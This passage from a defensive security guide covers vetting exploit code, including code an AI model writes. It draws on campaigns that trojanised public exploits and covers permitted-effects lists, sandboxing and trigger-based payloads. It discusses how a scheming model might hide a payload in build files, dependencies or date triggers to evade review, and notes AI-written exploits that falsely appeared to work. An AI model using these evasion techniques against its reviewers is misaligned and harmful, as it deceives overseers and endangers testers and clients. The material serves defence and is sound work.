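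A reviewer who read only the main script would have missed the configuration file and the package. Reviewers therefore have to check every file and package and ask why each is there. A tester might ask why a small exploit needs 45,000 lines of configuration, and could delete the file to see whether the exploit still works. Build files deserve special attention because they can run commands before the program starts. Sophos' *The strange tale of ischhfd83* describes 133 backdoored repositories, about a quarter of which posed as malware, exploits or attack tools. In 111 of the 133, the payload was in the build instructions, so anyone who compiled the program would have run it.

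Most of MUT-1244's victims were penetration testers, security researchers and criminals. Datadog Security Labs gives their number as dozens in one place and hundreds in another. The attacker also obtained more than 390,000 usernames and passwords, apparently for WordPress websites. Other criminals had probably already stolen these and then run them through the attacker's trojanised password checker.

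In November 2024 another team described a malicious package and a GitHub repository connected to it, and Datadog followed the shared malware from there. This was fairly easy because the attacker's fake accounts followed and copied one another's projects, most of them dated from October or November, and every malicious change carried the same author name. Several of the trojanised exploits had appeared on legitimate threat-intelligence sites, which collect exploits automatically, so a listing there is not evidence that anyone has checked the code.

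Datadog's researchers later ran the SecurePoC tool on the 49 repositories. El Yadmani and colleagues report the results for three of the hiding places, and in each case the tool directed the analyst to the right file. It flagged the binary file that held a payload, and decoded the encoded block into recognisable commands. In the long configuration file it flagged encoded strings that were harmless in themselves, but Datadog's researchers thought encoded text in such an enormous file would make any analyst suspicious.

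This is a good result for a simple tool, but the test favoured it. Every repository in the set was malicious, so the test could not measure false alarms. The test also left out the malicious package. SecurePoC reads the files in a repository but does not open the packages they name, so it would probably miss a payload in a package.

### ChocoPoC

The next major campaign relied on that. YesWeHack's *Don’t eat the ChocoPoCs!* (2026), written with the security company Sekoia, describes seven trojanised exploits that appeared on GitHub between November 2025 and June 2026. They were for prominent new flaws in firewalls, web software and a database. The malware, which the investigators named ChocoPoC, stole saved passwords, browser cookies, documents and command histories, and let the attacker run commands on the victim's machine.

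In the 2026 version, the exploit listed a package that looked harmless, which depended on a second package that claimed to print coloured text in a terminal. The second package contained a compiled file with the malicious code. The standard installation command fetches indirect dependencies automatically, so a victim may never have seen the second package's name.

YesWeHack, which runs a penetration-testing platform, was a target. On 25 June 2026 a GitHub user, probably unaware of the malware, suggested two website-plugin exploits for the company to use in its scanning work. Before running anything, the staff checked the code, its authors and all its dependencies. The account behind one exploit was two weeks old. That exploit needed a month-old package, which depended on another new package supplied only in compiled form.

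Reading the dependency list had exposed the package, and the staff then submitted the compiled file to VirusTotal, which reported no detections. They took the file apart anyway and found heavily disguised code. The payload also ran only when the full exploit was running, so testing the package by itself in a sandbox would not have revealed it either.

The investigators found two more repositories of related exploits by searching an archive of public exploits for the names of the two packages. They found others through the email addresses attached to the attacker's accounts. YesWeHack gives no count of victims. The inner package had about 2,400 downloads, but a download does not prove an infection. An earlier ChocoPoC exploit had also got into MDUT Extend, a Chinese penetration-testing tool, where a researcher analysed it in March 2026. People could therefore have received the malware from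 a tool they trusted without ever downloading a suspicious exploit.

### What carries over to AI-written exploits

Malware scanners raise the same false alarms on exploits written by an AI. A vetted user who asks for exploits all day will receive attack code, and antivirus products may flag any of it, whether or not it contains a hidden payload. A model that delivers a project of several files can also hide a payload in a build file, a data file or a dependency as easily as a person can, so everything it delivers needs to be read as carefully as the main script.

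El Yadmani and colleagues found a script, copied with small changes across several repositories, that did not exploit anything. It printed fake output suggesting that the attack was succeeding, while sending the tester's username and commands to an outside server. Output that looks right is therefore poor evidence that an exploit works. A known-answer test on a machine without the flaw would expose this script, because the script would still print its success messages.

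Reputation does not carry over. Against human attackers it still helps, as the two-week-old account in the ChocoPoC case shows, although attackers have learned to fake it or steal it:

- Stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, are cheap. In late November 2026 one group's accounts traded some 340,000 of them, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. The Exploit Intelligence Platform found 280 on a supposed exploit that deletes everything on the machine, which its author had posted to show how carelessly people run such code.
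- Signs of regular maintenance are just as cheap. The attacker that Sophos traced had automated the updates, and one repository showed almost 60,000 of them within months.
- An old account may be a stolen one. IT-Administrator's *Über 17.600 GitHub-Repositories verbreiten Malware* reports that a campaign in October 2026 used about 700 developer accounts that attackers appear to have taken over. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden text on GitHub that tries to manipulate AI models, found that the median attacking account was 2.8 years old.

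An exploit that a model has just written has no history to check. It comes from the same well-known provider whether or not it contains a payload. The provider's reputation is a reason to trust the company, but not the exploit, which the company did not write and has usually not read.

Lists of known malicious files do not help much either, because nobody has seen this file before. Even among the public exploits, VirusTotal had no record of 2,750 of the 5,226 different binaries that SecurePoC extracted. For a new file, the scanner has to rely on general signs of attack code, which the requested exploit shows even without a hidden payload. VirusTotal also shares submitted files with security companies, so an exploit for a flaw that a client has not yet repaired should not be uploaded there.

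Lists of malicious addresses have a similar weakness, which human attackers already exploit. ChocoPoC fetched its instructions through Mapbox, a legitimate map service. SecurePoC checks only the domain, the part of a web address that names the site, so it would miss a malicious page on a reputable domain. There is no reason to expect a model to choose an address already listed as malicious, and GPT-5.6 Sol used ordinary commercial services in the British test. An address that the task does not need is still a warning sign, even if no list includes it.

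The methods investigators used to find these campaigns would not work well for a single customer of an AI provider. Datadog, YesWeHack and Sophos each started with one suspicious item and found the rest because the attackers had reused names, packages, email addresses or code. Public exploits also have many readers, any of whom may report a hidden payload, whereas a vetted user may be the only person who sees a particular AI-written exploit. That user also can't search other customers' output for the same payload, though the provider could if it kept the output.

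The 2.5% rate measures how often people posted malicious exploits on one website, so it can't be used to estimate how often a model would add a payload to requested code.

However, the record of trojanised exploits written by people applies directly to anything a model takes from outside. If the model names a package, the tester can check who published it, when, and what else it installs, which is how YesWeHack caught ChocoPoC. If the model adapts a public exploit, the tester can check the original in the same way. The tester should also find out which repositories the model read, because some contain hidden instructions for AI models. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, 43 of the hidden texts were attacks, and 44% of those were designed to make the model reveal secrets such as access keys.

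Unlike someone downloading an exploit from GitHub, the vetted user can also ask the model to rewrite its work. El Yadmani and colleagues found several exploits with encrypted code that they could not read, and running it in a sandbox gave an incomplete picture because the attackers' servers had already closed. A tester who receives something similar from a model can refuse it and ask for readable source code, with no compiled files and as few packages as possible. Some exploits need a block of encoded machine instructions, but the tester can ask for the source and build the block from it. A scheming model could still hide a payload in readable code, but a reviewer would have a chance of seeing it.

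## Writing down what the code is allowed to do

A permitted-effects list is a written list of every connection, file, process and credential the code may touch. It gives the reviewer the detail that most requests leave out, and anything the code does that isn't on the list needs an explanation.

The tester should write the list before asking the model for the exploit, because someone who writes it afterwards will tend to copy down whatever the code does. The list can then also go into the prompt, since Anthropic's replays suggest that limits work best when stated at the start. However, a scheming model that has seen the list could keep its payload within it, so the tester should allow as little as possible.

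### An exploit for a test server

Suppose a tester owns a test server that runs a web application with a known flaw. Anyone who sends the application a specially formed request can run commands on the server. The tester wants a Python script that uses the flaw to open a shell back to the tester's machine. The server's address is 10.0.0.20 and the tester's is 10.0.0.10, both on a private network. The script runs on one machine and affects the other, so the list has a column for each.

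| | On the tester's machine | On the test server |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Connect to 10.0.0.20, port 8080; accept one connection on port 9001, from 10.0.0.20 only | Connect once to 10.0.0.10, port 9001 |
| Files | Read the script and the Python installation; write run.log in the working folder | Read what the shell needs to start; create, change and delete nothing, apart from the server's usual log entries |
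| Processes | One Python process, which starts no other program | One shell, under the web application's own account; the application keeps running |
| Credentials | None | None |
| Dependencies | Python's standard library | Programs already on the server; no downloads |
| Clean-up | Close port 9001 and exit; keep run.log | End the shell when the connection closes; leave nothing but log entries |

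The list covers everything the code does by itself, before and after the shell opens, but not the commands that the tester types into the shell. Both addresses are numeric, so the code has no reason to look up a domain name. A lookup would fall outside the list even if no connection followed.

Side effects on the server are easy to forget. Metasploit requires authors to declare them for each new module (a single exploit or tool). The categories in Metasploit's *Definition of Module Reliability Side Effects and Stability* include files left on the target, changed settings, traces in logs and locked accounts. Authors also have to state whether the module might crash the service and whether the service would restart. A tester can use these categories to find gaps in a list of what the code is allowed to do.

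A list of permitted effects cannot expose a weakened step, because an exploit that does nothing stays within every limit. The tester should therefore also write down the required result. In this example, the script must open a shell on the vulnerable server, but on a repaired copy it must open no shell and report failure. Metasploit has received several AI-written submissions that "looked really neat, and did nothing it said it did". The project now closes contributions that lack concrete test steps or evidence of testing.

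### Rules for how the model writes the code

The request should also include a few rules about the code itself, which make it easier to check against the list.

The code should contain no network addresses, and the tester should supply them each time the script runs. A fixed address is less suspicious in a model's exploit than in a public one, because the tester may have mentioned it in the prompt. Any address in the code breaks this rule, so the reviewer does not have to judge whether it looks suspicious. A text search will find most addresses, with some false alarms. In the sample that El Yadmani and colleagues checked by hand, 42 of the 160 strings flagged as numeric addresses were version numbers. A search can miss an address that the program assembles while running, so the tester also has to block connections that are not on the list of allowed connections.

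The code should contain no unexplained encoded data either. If the exploit needs an encoded block, the model should state what the block decodes to, why the program needs it and how to rebuild it from source. When an exploit relies on fixed memory addresses, Metasploit's *Acceptance Guidelines* similarly require its author to document which instructions each address points to and which library contains them.

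Dependencies should be few, and the request should name each one and pin it to an exact version. Otherwise the installer may fetch a newer version than the one the reviewer checked. A version number is not always enough. *GoLeash* (Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella, 2025) describes an attacker who published an imitation of BoltDB, a database package for the Go programming language, that worked normally but also let the attacker run commands. After Go's download service had stored a copy, the attacker changed the public repository so that the version label pointed to clean code. Anyone who then inspected the repository saw nothing wrong, but the download service kept supplying the malicious copy for years. The reviewer should therefore inspect the downloaded copy and record its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.

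Every file, function and package needs a stated purpose, such as "sends the request" or "waits for the shell". The reviewer can then check whether each part does anything its purpose does not require. Metasploit's guidelines call for each module to have a clear and obvious goal, and discourage writing modules that launch other modules.

The model should write the smallest program that does the job. An extra feature adds code to read and often needs extra permissions. For example, if the script also searched for other vulnerable servers, the tester would have to allow connections to many more addresses, and a callback would be harder to notice among them.

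The last rule can conflict with the one about dependencies. If the model writes the exploit as a Metasploit module, the new code will be shorter because Metasploit's libraries handle the connections and the shell, but the exploit will depend on a very large toolkit. This is probably a good trade for a tester who already uses Metasploit, since many people have read and used its libraries and nobody else will have read the model's code.

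### What permission tools can express

Software can enforce part of the list. Deno, for example, runs code written in JavaScript or TypeScript. According to Deno's *Security and permissions*, that code has no access by default to files, the network, other programs or environment variables (settings that often include passwords and keys). The user can grant access when starting the code, and can limit it to a particular address, folder or variable.

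If the tester asked for the exploit in JavaScript and ran it with Deno, much of the table's middle column would translate directly into permission flags. The network entry would become `--allow-net=10.0.0.20:8080,10.0.0.10:9001`, and the file entry would become `--allow-write=run.log`. The process and credential entries would need no flags, because Deno denies any access the user has not granted. The tester can save these permissions in a file and keep it with the code.

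Some entries are harder to express as Deno permissions. The network setting covers both making and accepting connections, as Deno's *Permissions* explains, so the tester cannot allow port 9001 for incoming connections only. Permissions also apply to all code in the same thread, so a package meant only to colour text could use the network access granted to the exploit. Deno does not check permissions when it loads the packages named at the start of a program. To enforce the dependency entry, the tester has to fix the versions in a separate lock file and tell Deno to use only packages it has already downloaded.

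Deno also cannot restrict other programs that the code starts or compiled libraries that it loads. Its documentation advises treating permission for either as full access. The example needs neither, so the tester can refuse both. But the shell runs on the test server, where Deno has no control, so the tester has to rely on a firewall and the limits of the web application's account there.

Google's *Capslock* (2023) finds which privileged operations, or capabilities, a Go program uses, without running the program. It traces function calls through all the dependencies to the standard functions that do things like open files and make connections. Other tools compare the results with a written list. For example, pkg.go.dev's *depcaps* lets a user accept particular capabilities for the whole program or for one package.

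Capslock's categories are too coarse for most of the example's list. Google puts every kind of connecting and listening under a single network capability, and reading and changing files under another, so an exploit with only the requested shell and an exploit with a second, hidden shell would both show up as using the network. Capslock is more useful for checking a package that should not use the network at all. It can report calls that never happen in practice. It cannot analyse C code, assembly code or outside programs, though it reports that the code being checked uses them.

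Cesarano and colleagues compared Capslock with their own tool, GoLeash, which monitors each package while the program runs. They altered packages in five large Go programs by adding code that sent system information to an outside server. Among packages that ran during the test, Capslock's detection rate was on average about 65 percentage points lower than GoLeash's, partly because Capslock's categories are broad. But Capslock can also examine code that never runs. In Kubernetes, the largest of the five programs, it detected the added code in 469 of 721 packages that GoLeash could not observe.

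A tool's suggested settings may not suit exploits. One tool on pkg.go.dev stores a program's Capslock results and reports any new capability. Its documentation suggests that most projects ignore the noisy categories, and its sample settings ignore file and network access. Those settings are reasonable for a large application that uses both constantly, but in an exploit they would hide callbacks and credential theft.

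Neither Deno nor Capslock handles Python. In El Yadmani and colleagues' collection of exploit repositories, nearly half of those whose language GitHub could identify were in Python. Harvey's *Measuring Least Privilege* describes an experimental version of Capslock for Rust and work on one for Java. A tester who wants Python can enforce the list with the operating system's controls, while one who reads JavaScript comfortably could ask for the exploit in JavaScript and run it under Deno.

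### How a list can go wrong

The tester may not know what the exploit needs. For example, the flaw may work only if the server fetches a second file from the tester's machine, and then even an exploit with no hidden payload will do something the list doesn't allow. If the tester instead writes the list by running the model's exploit and recording what it does, the list will include the actions of any hidden payload. GoLeash builds its lists by monitoring programs as they run, but in the experiment Cesarano and colleagues recorded normal behaviour before they planted anything malicious.

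The tester should learn the requirements from a source other than the model's exploit, such as the vendor's description of the flaw or an exploit that others have checked. The Exploit Database (Exploit-DB) requires authors to state the affected software version and tests submissions in a lab when it can.

If no such source exists, the tester can start with a narrow list, run the code in a sandbox and consider each refused action separately. Deno can ask for permission as the program runs, but its prompt includes an option to allow all network access, which a tester eager to get the script working may choose. If the prompts are switched off, the tester has to stop and edit the list.

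A list can also be so broad that it misses many payloads. In the GoLeash experiment, the researchers planted 3,265 payloads of five kinds, one at a time. Separate lists for each package caught 98% of them, while a single list for the whole program caught 32%. The single list missed all 653 payloads that sent out system information, because each program already used the network for something else.

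These lists recorded kinds of activity, such as sending data, but not addresses. A single list of permitted addresses would probably have done much better. For a short exploit, listing exact addresses and ports is also easier than writing a separate list for each package.

Broad file permissions can allow more than the tester intended. Some operating systems present a running program's memory and settings as files. Vulners' *CVE-2024-34346* describes how permission to read every file in Deno could therefore expose environment variables, and permission to write every file could amount to full access. The remedy is to list the particular files, addresses and ports the task needs instead of "all files" or "the network".

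Credentials need the same care when a task does require them. In 2023, Microsoft researchers meant to share one dataset but used an access token that gave full control of an internal storage account, exposing 38 terabytes of data. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of an overly permissive rule.

If the tester has the model write the list because it probably knows more about the flaw, a scheming model could include its payload's connection, and the exploit would then match the list. A model could also make honest mistakes. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, had a language model turn 372 plain-English access rules into code with a single prompt. Only 15.3% of the results passed all the checks, which covered style as well as behaviour. The model dropped the ownership condition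 from 60% of the rules that had one, and got 62.5% of the prohibitions wrong. Judging by the percentages, these groups were probably small, but dropping a condition is dangerous because it makes a rule broader. In one typical failure, a rule about "the assigned nurse" became a rule about every nurse.

People also make mistakes in these rules. Mostofa and colleagues examined 228 software projects and found that between 40.6% and 55.7% of the developers' rule sets, depending on the rule language, failed that language's official checking tool. The tool checks mainly for errors of form, so the figures don't measure how many rules were too permissive. They suggest that a second opinion is worthwhile even when an expert writes the rules.

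Mostofa and colleagues used one model to write rules and another to write test cases for them. In one rule language the two agreed on more than 98% of the cases, and in another on only 76–80%. Both models worked from the same documents, so they could make the same mistake, and the researchers warn that agreement alone does not prove the rules are correct. Human reviewers also checked a sample of 390 test cases and confirmed more than 90% as correct.

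For an exploit, the tester can draft the list of what the code is allowed to do, then ask a model from another developer what is missing. That model should see the description of the flaw but not the exploit. Even if the model argues convincingly for an entry, the tester should add it only after confirming in the vendor's description or a checked exploit that it is needed.

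## Running the code in a sandbox

The permitted-effects list is useful only if the tester can find out what the code touches. One way is to run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the tester can record what it does without letting it reach real systems. A sandbox is good at exposing payloads that act immediately, but much worse at exposing dormant payloads, which wait for some condition, and repeating the same run does not fix that.

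### The procedure

The tester starts with a disposable machine, normally a virtual one. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one (the host), and the tester can delete it afterwards. UT Austin RSOC's *The exploit was real. The trap was hiding in its dependencies* (2026) advises security staff to keep real credentials, shared drives and their main browser profile off any machine that runs a downloaded exploit.

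The tester also puts the vulnerable target in the sandbox, because without it the exploit would stop at its first failed connection and the tester would learn very little about the rest of the code. In the test-server example, the tester builds a second virtual machine running the flawed web application and a third running the repaired version. The machines use the addresses on the list, and whichever server is switched on uses the server's address. Their private network has no connection to the outside.

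Another virtual machine simulates the internet. When the code looks up a domain name, this machine returns an address inside the sandbox. When the code connects to that address, the machine accepts the connection and stores whatever arrives. Disconnecting the network entirely would be just as safe, but many programs stop after a failed lookup. The tester would then know that the code had tried to reach a domain, but not what it would have sent.

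A sandbox needs network controls as well as an isolated machine. In the July tests, no model tried to break out of AISI's virtual machines, because the internet connection was already open. AISI is now adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action during a test.

The tester then plants decoy credentials, such as a cloud access key and a login key, where a program would expect to find real ones. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use them, so any use is a warning sign. If a decoy key belongs to a real but empty account, the account's provider can report any later attempt to log in with it, even if the key left the sandbox by a route the recorder missed. If the tester uses different decoys in each run, they can identify which run leaked.

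Decoys have to be convincing. *PHANTOM* (2026) warns that a skilled attacker can recognise a key as fake if it was generated from a template, with a default region and a generic user name. The names on the decoys should therefore suit the machine they are on, without revealing anything about a real client.

Next, the tester installs every dependency, with the recorder already running in case one of them acts during installation. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,420 malicious packages from npm, the main public repository for JavaScript. In 72% of them, the attacker misused scripts that run automatically at installation, and 21% had no malicious JavaScript anywhere else. The enclosure has no internet connection, so the tester has to download the packages beforehand and install them from a local copy. The example exploit uses only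 Python's standard library, so it should install nothing.

The recorder should run outside the guest (the virtual machine under test), because code that gains administrator rights inside the guest can switch off a recorder or edit its logs. The host can capture all network traffic and compare the guest's disk before and after the run, but file reads and new processes are harder to see from outside. The tester can log these with gVisor, a sandbox that sits between a program and the real operating system and can record the program's system calls (its requests to open files, start other programs or make connections). Some exploits will not work under gVisor because they need a real operating system to attack. For those, the tester can run a recorder inside the guest that sends each event to the host immediately, so the code cannot erase it later.

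The record should cover network, file and process events together. In *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*, Tan, Brierley and colleagues (2026) staged seven attacks and compared the logs with what had happened. The best single source of logs showed fewer than 40% of the expected attack steps, and combining two complementary sources showed about 1.6 times as many. Their attacks spread across several machines and services, so a short exploit should be easier to follow. A tester can also reject the code after finding one unexplained step, without reconstructing the whole attack.

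The tester runs the exploit against the vulnerable server, then against the repaired one, then with the server switched off. These are known-answer tests, in which the first run should open the shell and the other two should report failure. The last two runs also test the error handling and the clean-up after a failure, which never run when the attack works. The recorder should stay on after each run while the tester restarts both machines.

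Finally, the host saves the record and deletes the virtual machines. Deleting only the exploit's own folder is not enough, because the code may have left something elsewhere. If the tester later uses the exploit on a real system, they should use the original file, confirmed by a matching cryptographic hash, rather than a copy that has been through the sandbox.

### A sample record

A run of the example exploit against the vulnerable server might produce this record, in which the exploit contains a hidden payload.

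| Seconds | Machine | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | Tester's | Python starts and reads the script |
| 0.21 | Tester's | Python opens run.log for writing |
| 0.22 | Tester's | Python begins listening on port 9001 |
| 0.25 | Tester's | Python connects to 10.0.0.20, port 8080 |
| 0.33 | Server | The web application starts a shell |
| 0.34 | Server | The shell connects to 10.0.0.10, port 9001 |
| 1.20 | Tester's | Python reads a decoy cloud key |
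| 1.22 | Tester's | Python looks up the domain stats.example |
| 1.23 | Simulated network | The lookup service returns 10.0.0.50 |
| 1.25 | Tester's | Python connects to 10.0.0.50, port 443, and sends 412 bytes |
| 30.10 | Server | The connection closes and the shell ends |
| 30.12 | Tester's | Python closes port 9001 and exits |
| 60.00 | Both | The machines restart; the recorder logs no further connections |

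The tester's list does not allow the code to read the key or to make the lookup and connection that follow. On a machine with no network, the record of the payload would have ended at 1.22 seconds with a failed lookup.

If the code encrypts the 412 bytes, the tester may not be able to read them. The simulated network can often decrypt the traffic if the tester sets the guest to trust the network's certificate. Some programs accept only one particular certificate and will refuse to connect, but the tester still has the lookup and the attempted connection, which are reason enough to reject this exploit.

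A record that shows no suspicious activity is useful evidence only if the recorder works. Before relying on such a record, the tester can run a harmless script that reads a decoy file and connects to an address not on the list, then check that both events appear.

### How well sandboxes detect malicious packages

Nobody seems to have measured how often a sandbox reveals a hidden payload in an exploit that a model wrote. The nearest evidence comes from malicious packages in public repositories.

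The best-known tool for this is Package Analysis, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). *Introducing Package Analysis* (Brown and Wheeler, 2022) explains that the tool checks which files a package accesses, which addresses it connects to and which commands it runs. In its first month it found more than 200 malicious packages on PyPI and npm. Most of them ran a simple, undisguised script that reported the name of the machine or user. Brown and Wheeler thought that security researchers hoping for rewards had probably written these packages. The early results therefore show that the method works on undisguised malware.

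*Pack-A-Mal* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Package Analysis installs a package, imports it into a program and then executes it, with a default running time of 10 seconds. The tool records the package's behaviour but does not judge whether it is malicious, so its measured accuracy also depends on who or what interprets the record. In *Towards Classifying Benign And Malicious Packages Using Machine Learning*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a statistical classifier on the numbers of commands, domains and addresses in each record. In *PyFEX*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave the records to the language model GPT-5 and compared the results with those of their own tool, which forces a program to reveal more of its behaviour.

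Two other studies used different recorders. Guo and colleagues tested the tracing mode of Packj, another package checker. In *DySec*, Mehedi, Islam and colleagues (2025) installed 14,271 Python packages on a cluster of 16 small computers and recorded each for 120 seconds. Some of the percentages below are calculated from other figures in the studies.

| Study | Method | Repository | Malicious packages caught | Harmless packages flagged |
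|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Package Analysis, running the code only | PyPI | 45% | 45% |
| Wang and colleagues | Package Analysis, also reading the code | PyPI | 84% | 6% |
| Wang and colleagues | PyFEX | PyPI | 99.9% | 1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Package Analysis with a classifier | npm | 82% | 2–3% |
| Guo and colleagues | Packj, tracing mode | npm | 95% | 64% |
| Mehedi and colleagues | DySec | PyPI | 95% | 3% |

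In the first row, running the code did no better than chance, while Nguyen and colleagues got good results from the same tool. The packages explain part of the difference. After Wang and colleagues removed near-copies from their collection, 2,961 malicious packages remained, and 59% of these either checked their surroundings before acting or hid their payload where an ordinary run would not reach it. Nguyen and colleagues also made their task easier by labelling some packages as malicious because of the commands they ran or the domains they contacted, and then training the classifier on counts of commands and domains.

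The 99.9% for PyFEX is probably too high as well. Wang and colleagues inspected their own tool's failures on the original collection, found 112 packages that were not malicious, and removed them before the comparison. The collection's maintainers confirmed the errors, so the removals were justified, but nobody searched as hard for errors whose correction would have helped the competing tools. A 90-day trial on new PyPI uploads is more convincing. PyFEX's detector flagged 222 of 50,427 packages, and a manual check confirmed that 212 were malicious, though the trial could not show how many malicious packages the detector missed.

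Packj flagged so many harmless packages because they use the same operating-system functions as malicious ones, much as malware scanners flag ordinary exploits. These false alarms matter less to someone testing an exploit, who is checking more specifically whether the code did anything outside the list and can spend hours on one program instead of 10 seconds.

The missed packages matter more, because a payload that never acts in the sandbox leaves nothing to compare with the list. Estimates of how often malware hides this way differ widely. Guo and colleagues found no evasion technique in 80% of their malicious npm packages, which they attribute to npm not scanning packages before publication, so that simple attacks still succeed. A scheming model that expected a vetted user to test its output would have more reason to hide its payload, so the 59% that Wang and colleagues found is probably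 the better guide there, though people wrote those packages too.

### Dormant payloads

Human-written malware mostly waits for simple conditions. Of the packages Wang and colleagues studied, 664 looked for particular files or programs on the machine, 486 checked the operating system, 345 used delays and 184 looked for signs of a sandbox. *QUT-DV25* (2025), which describes a dataset of the same size and make-up as the one used for DySec, leaves attacks that depend on their environment to future work. DySec's high detection rate may therefore be weak evidence of how well it detects such attacks.

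The most direct countermeasure is to make the sandbox resemble the machine where the tester will use the exploit. It should have the same operating system, a normal amount of memory, a plausible user name and the usual programs. A payload that waits for those things will then run in the sandbox, where it does no harm.

Some payloads run only after a delay or on a certain date, so the tester needs to control the clock. *JavaSith* (2025) describes a sandbox for browser extensions and npm packages that replaces the timers and date functions a program uses, so that a week can be simulated in moments. The tester can do something similar by setting the virtual machine's clock to several dates, including those of the planned job. Because a payload set for an untested date will stay dormant, *JavaSith* also recommends searching the code for references to dates. An exploit for a web server rarely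 needs the date, so even one such reference deserves an explanation.

Forced execution can run a hidden payload without anyone having to guess the condition that triggers it. PyFEX, a modified version of the program that runs Python code, splits the run in two whenever the code reaches a decision, such as "if the date is after 1 March". One copy takes the branch the code would normally take and the other takes the opposite branch, so a payload behind the decision runs whatever the date is. The copies merge again where the branches meet. Without merging, the number of copies grows very quickly. Wang and colleagues estimated an average of at least 955 processes per package without merging, compared with 44 with it.

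PyFEX also calls functions that the program has not called. In 564 of the packages, about 19%, the payload ran only when another program called a particular function. Calling unused functions made PyFEX execute 47% more statements.

A tester can get part of this benefit without special software. Coverage tools, available for most programming languages, list the lines that never ran. A short exploit should have few such lines, and the tester can change the inputs until they run or pass them to a reviewer. If the request ruled out unused functions, the reviewer can delete any that remain and check that the exploit still works.

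Forced execution can create situations that could never occur, so some of what it records would not happen in real use. It may also fail to reveal code that stays encrypted until the right condition supplies the key, which is another reason to refuse encoded data. PyFEX works only on Python, so it could miss a payload in a compiled library or in the commands that the exploit sends to the server.

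### Other ways a payload can stay out of the record

Some payloads act only when several parts are present together. A package that does nothing by itself may act when the main script loads it, as ChocoPoC's did. The tester should run all the delivered files together, in the order and folders in which they will be used. If the model wrote several programs for one job, such as an exploit and a clean-up script, the tester should run them one after another on the same machines, without resetting the machines in between. This still won't trigger payloads that need software found only on the real system, or programs the tester has not yet asked for.

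In an ordinary sandbox, malware that fails to connect to a server can stop before the sandbox records what it does next. When Wang and colleagues tried the attackers' servers in their records, only 29 were still reachable. PyFEX catches the connection error and supplies a stand-in for the missing reply, which kept the affected packages running for an average of 93 more statements. A simulated network is less thorough because it may not return the sort of reply the code expects. Vu and colleagues still list simulated services among their plans for Pack-A-Mal, their extension of Package Analysis.

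Neither approach can supply the attacker's real instructions. If a payload fetches and runs instructions from an outside server, the sandbox may show the request but not the harm they would cause. The tester can act on the request alone, since the list does not allow it.

A more practical problem is that many exploits attack firewalls and other commercial appliances that a tester cannot easily copy. YesWeHack notes that checking an exploit against realistic configurations often means contacting systems on the internet. The best substitute is a trial version from the manufacturer, run inside the sandbox. If there is none, the tester can write a small program that gives the replies the exploit expects. This will get more of the code to run, but it cannot show that the exploit works or what it does to the real appliance.

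Harm can also begin after the test. One stage of ChocoPoC started only when the victim next opened Python, and 396 of the packages in Wang and colleagues' collection changed a file that runs whenever the user opens a command line. The tester should therefore restart the machines with the recorder on, log in, open a command line and start Python again. Comparing the disk before and after the run will show the changed files even if nothing has used them yet. This comparison covers only the machines in the enclosure. Only plain text should leave the enclosure, because anything hidden in a results file will go with it if the tester copies it out and opens it on an office computer.

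Exploit code is also more likely than ordinary software to damage the sandbox, because the tester may have asked for code that breaks through a boundary. An exploit for a flaw in virtualisation software, for example, should never run in a sandbox that uses the same product. The host should be a spare, fully updated computer with no connection to the office network, and the tester should be prepared to erase it. DySec's cluster of small computers shows that separate hardware need not cost much. In DySec's tests, 19 malicious packages froze the machine and one shut it down, so the tester should send the record to a different machine during the run.

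Even on a spare computer, the virtualisation software could have an unknown flaw, or a payload could survive in the firmware after the disk is erased. Both seem unlikely with an exploit for a web application but more plausible with one for an operating system, which is a good reason to use the host only for this work. AISI advises that containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries, and the same applies to code the model writes.

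### How much clean runs prove

Suppose a payload acts at random on a fraction *p* of runs, and the sandbox records it every time it acts. If the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

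So 30 clean runs put an upper bound of about 10% on the payload's rate, 300 put it at about 1%, and 3,000 at about 0.1%. The 1% limit on AISI's 297 sabotage scenarios comes from the same calculation. The bound means that a payload with a higher rate would have produced only clean runs less than one time in twenty, not that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

At a minute each, 300 automated runs take five hours, which is practical for an important exploit. But a payload that acts in 1% of runs would still have a 63% chance of acting at least once if the tester used the exploit 100 times.

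The rule doesn't work for a payload that waits for a particular condition, because it assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of the occasions on which somebody will use the code. Running the code 300 times on one machine in one afternoon tests only one set of conditions. Suppose the payload is set for 1 March and the tester completes all 300 runs in February, with the clock showing the correct date. The chance that the payload acts is zero on each of those runs, and would still be zero if the tester did 3,000 runs that month. On 1 March it becomes 100%. The 1% bound is correct for February but doesn't apply to March, which is what the tester wanted to know about.

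Conditional triggers also seem to be more common than random ones. Wang and colleagues list nine ways their packages avoided analysis while running, and all nine involve a delay or a check on the machine, its network or its user.

It therefore makes sense to use most of the runs to test different conditions. The tester could divide 300 runs into 15 sets of 20, changing the date, user name, installed programs or target between sets. Twenty clean runs in a set would give a loose upper bound, about 15%, on the chance that a random trigger fires in any one run. But a payload that always acts under one set's conditions would appear in all 20 runs of that set.

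Sandbox tests can't cover every combination of conditions, since ten yes-or-no conditions already make 1,024 combinations. The tester should start with the combination that matches the planned job, using the same date, machine names and software. A payload might still detect a difference between the sandbox and the real system, so the tester should keep outbound connections blocked and real credentials off the machine when running the exploit outside the sandbox.

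## Comparing the code's behaviour with the specification

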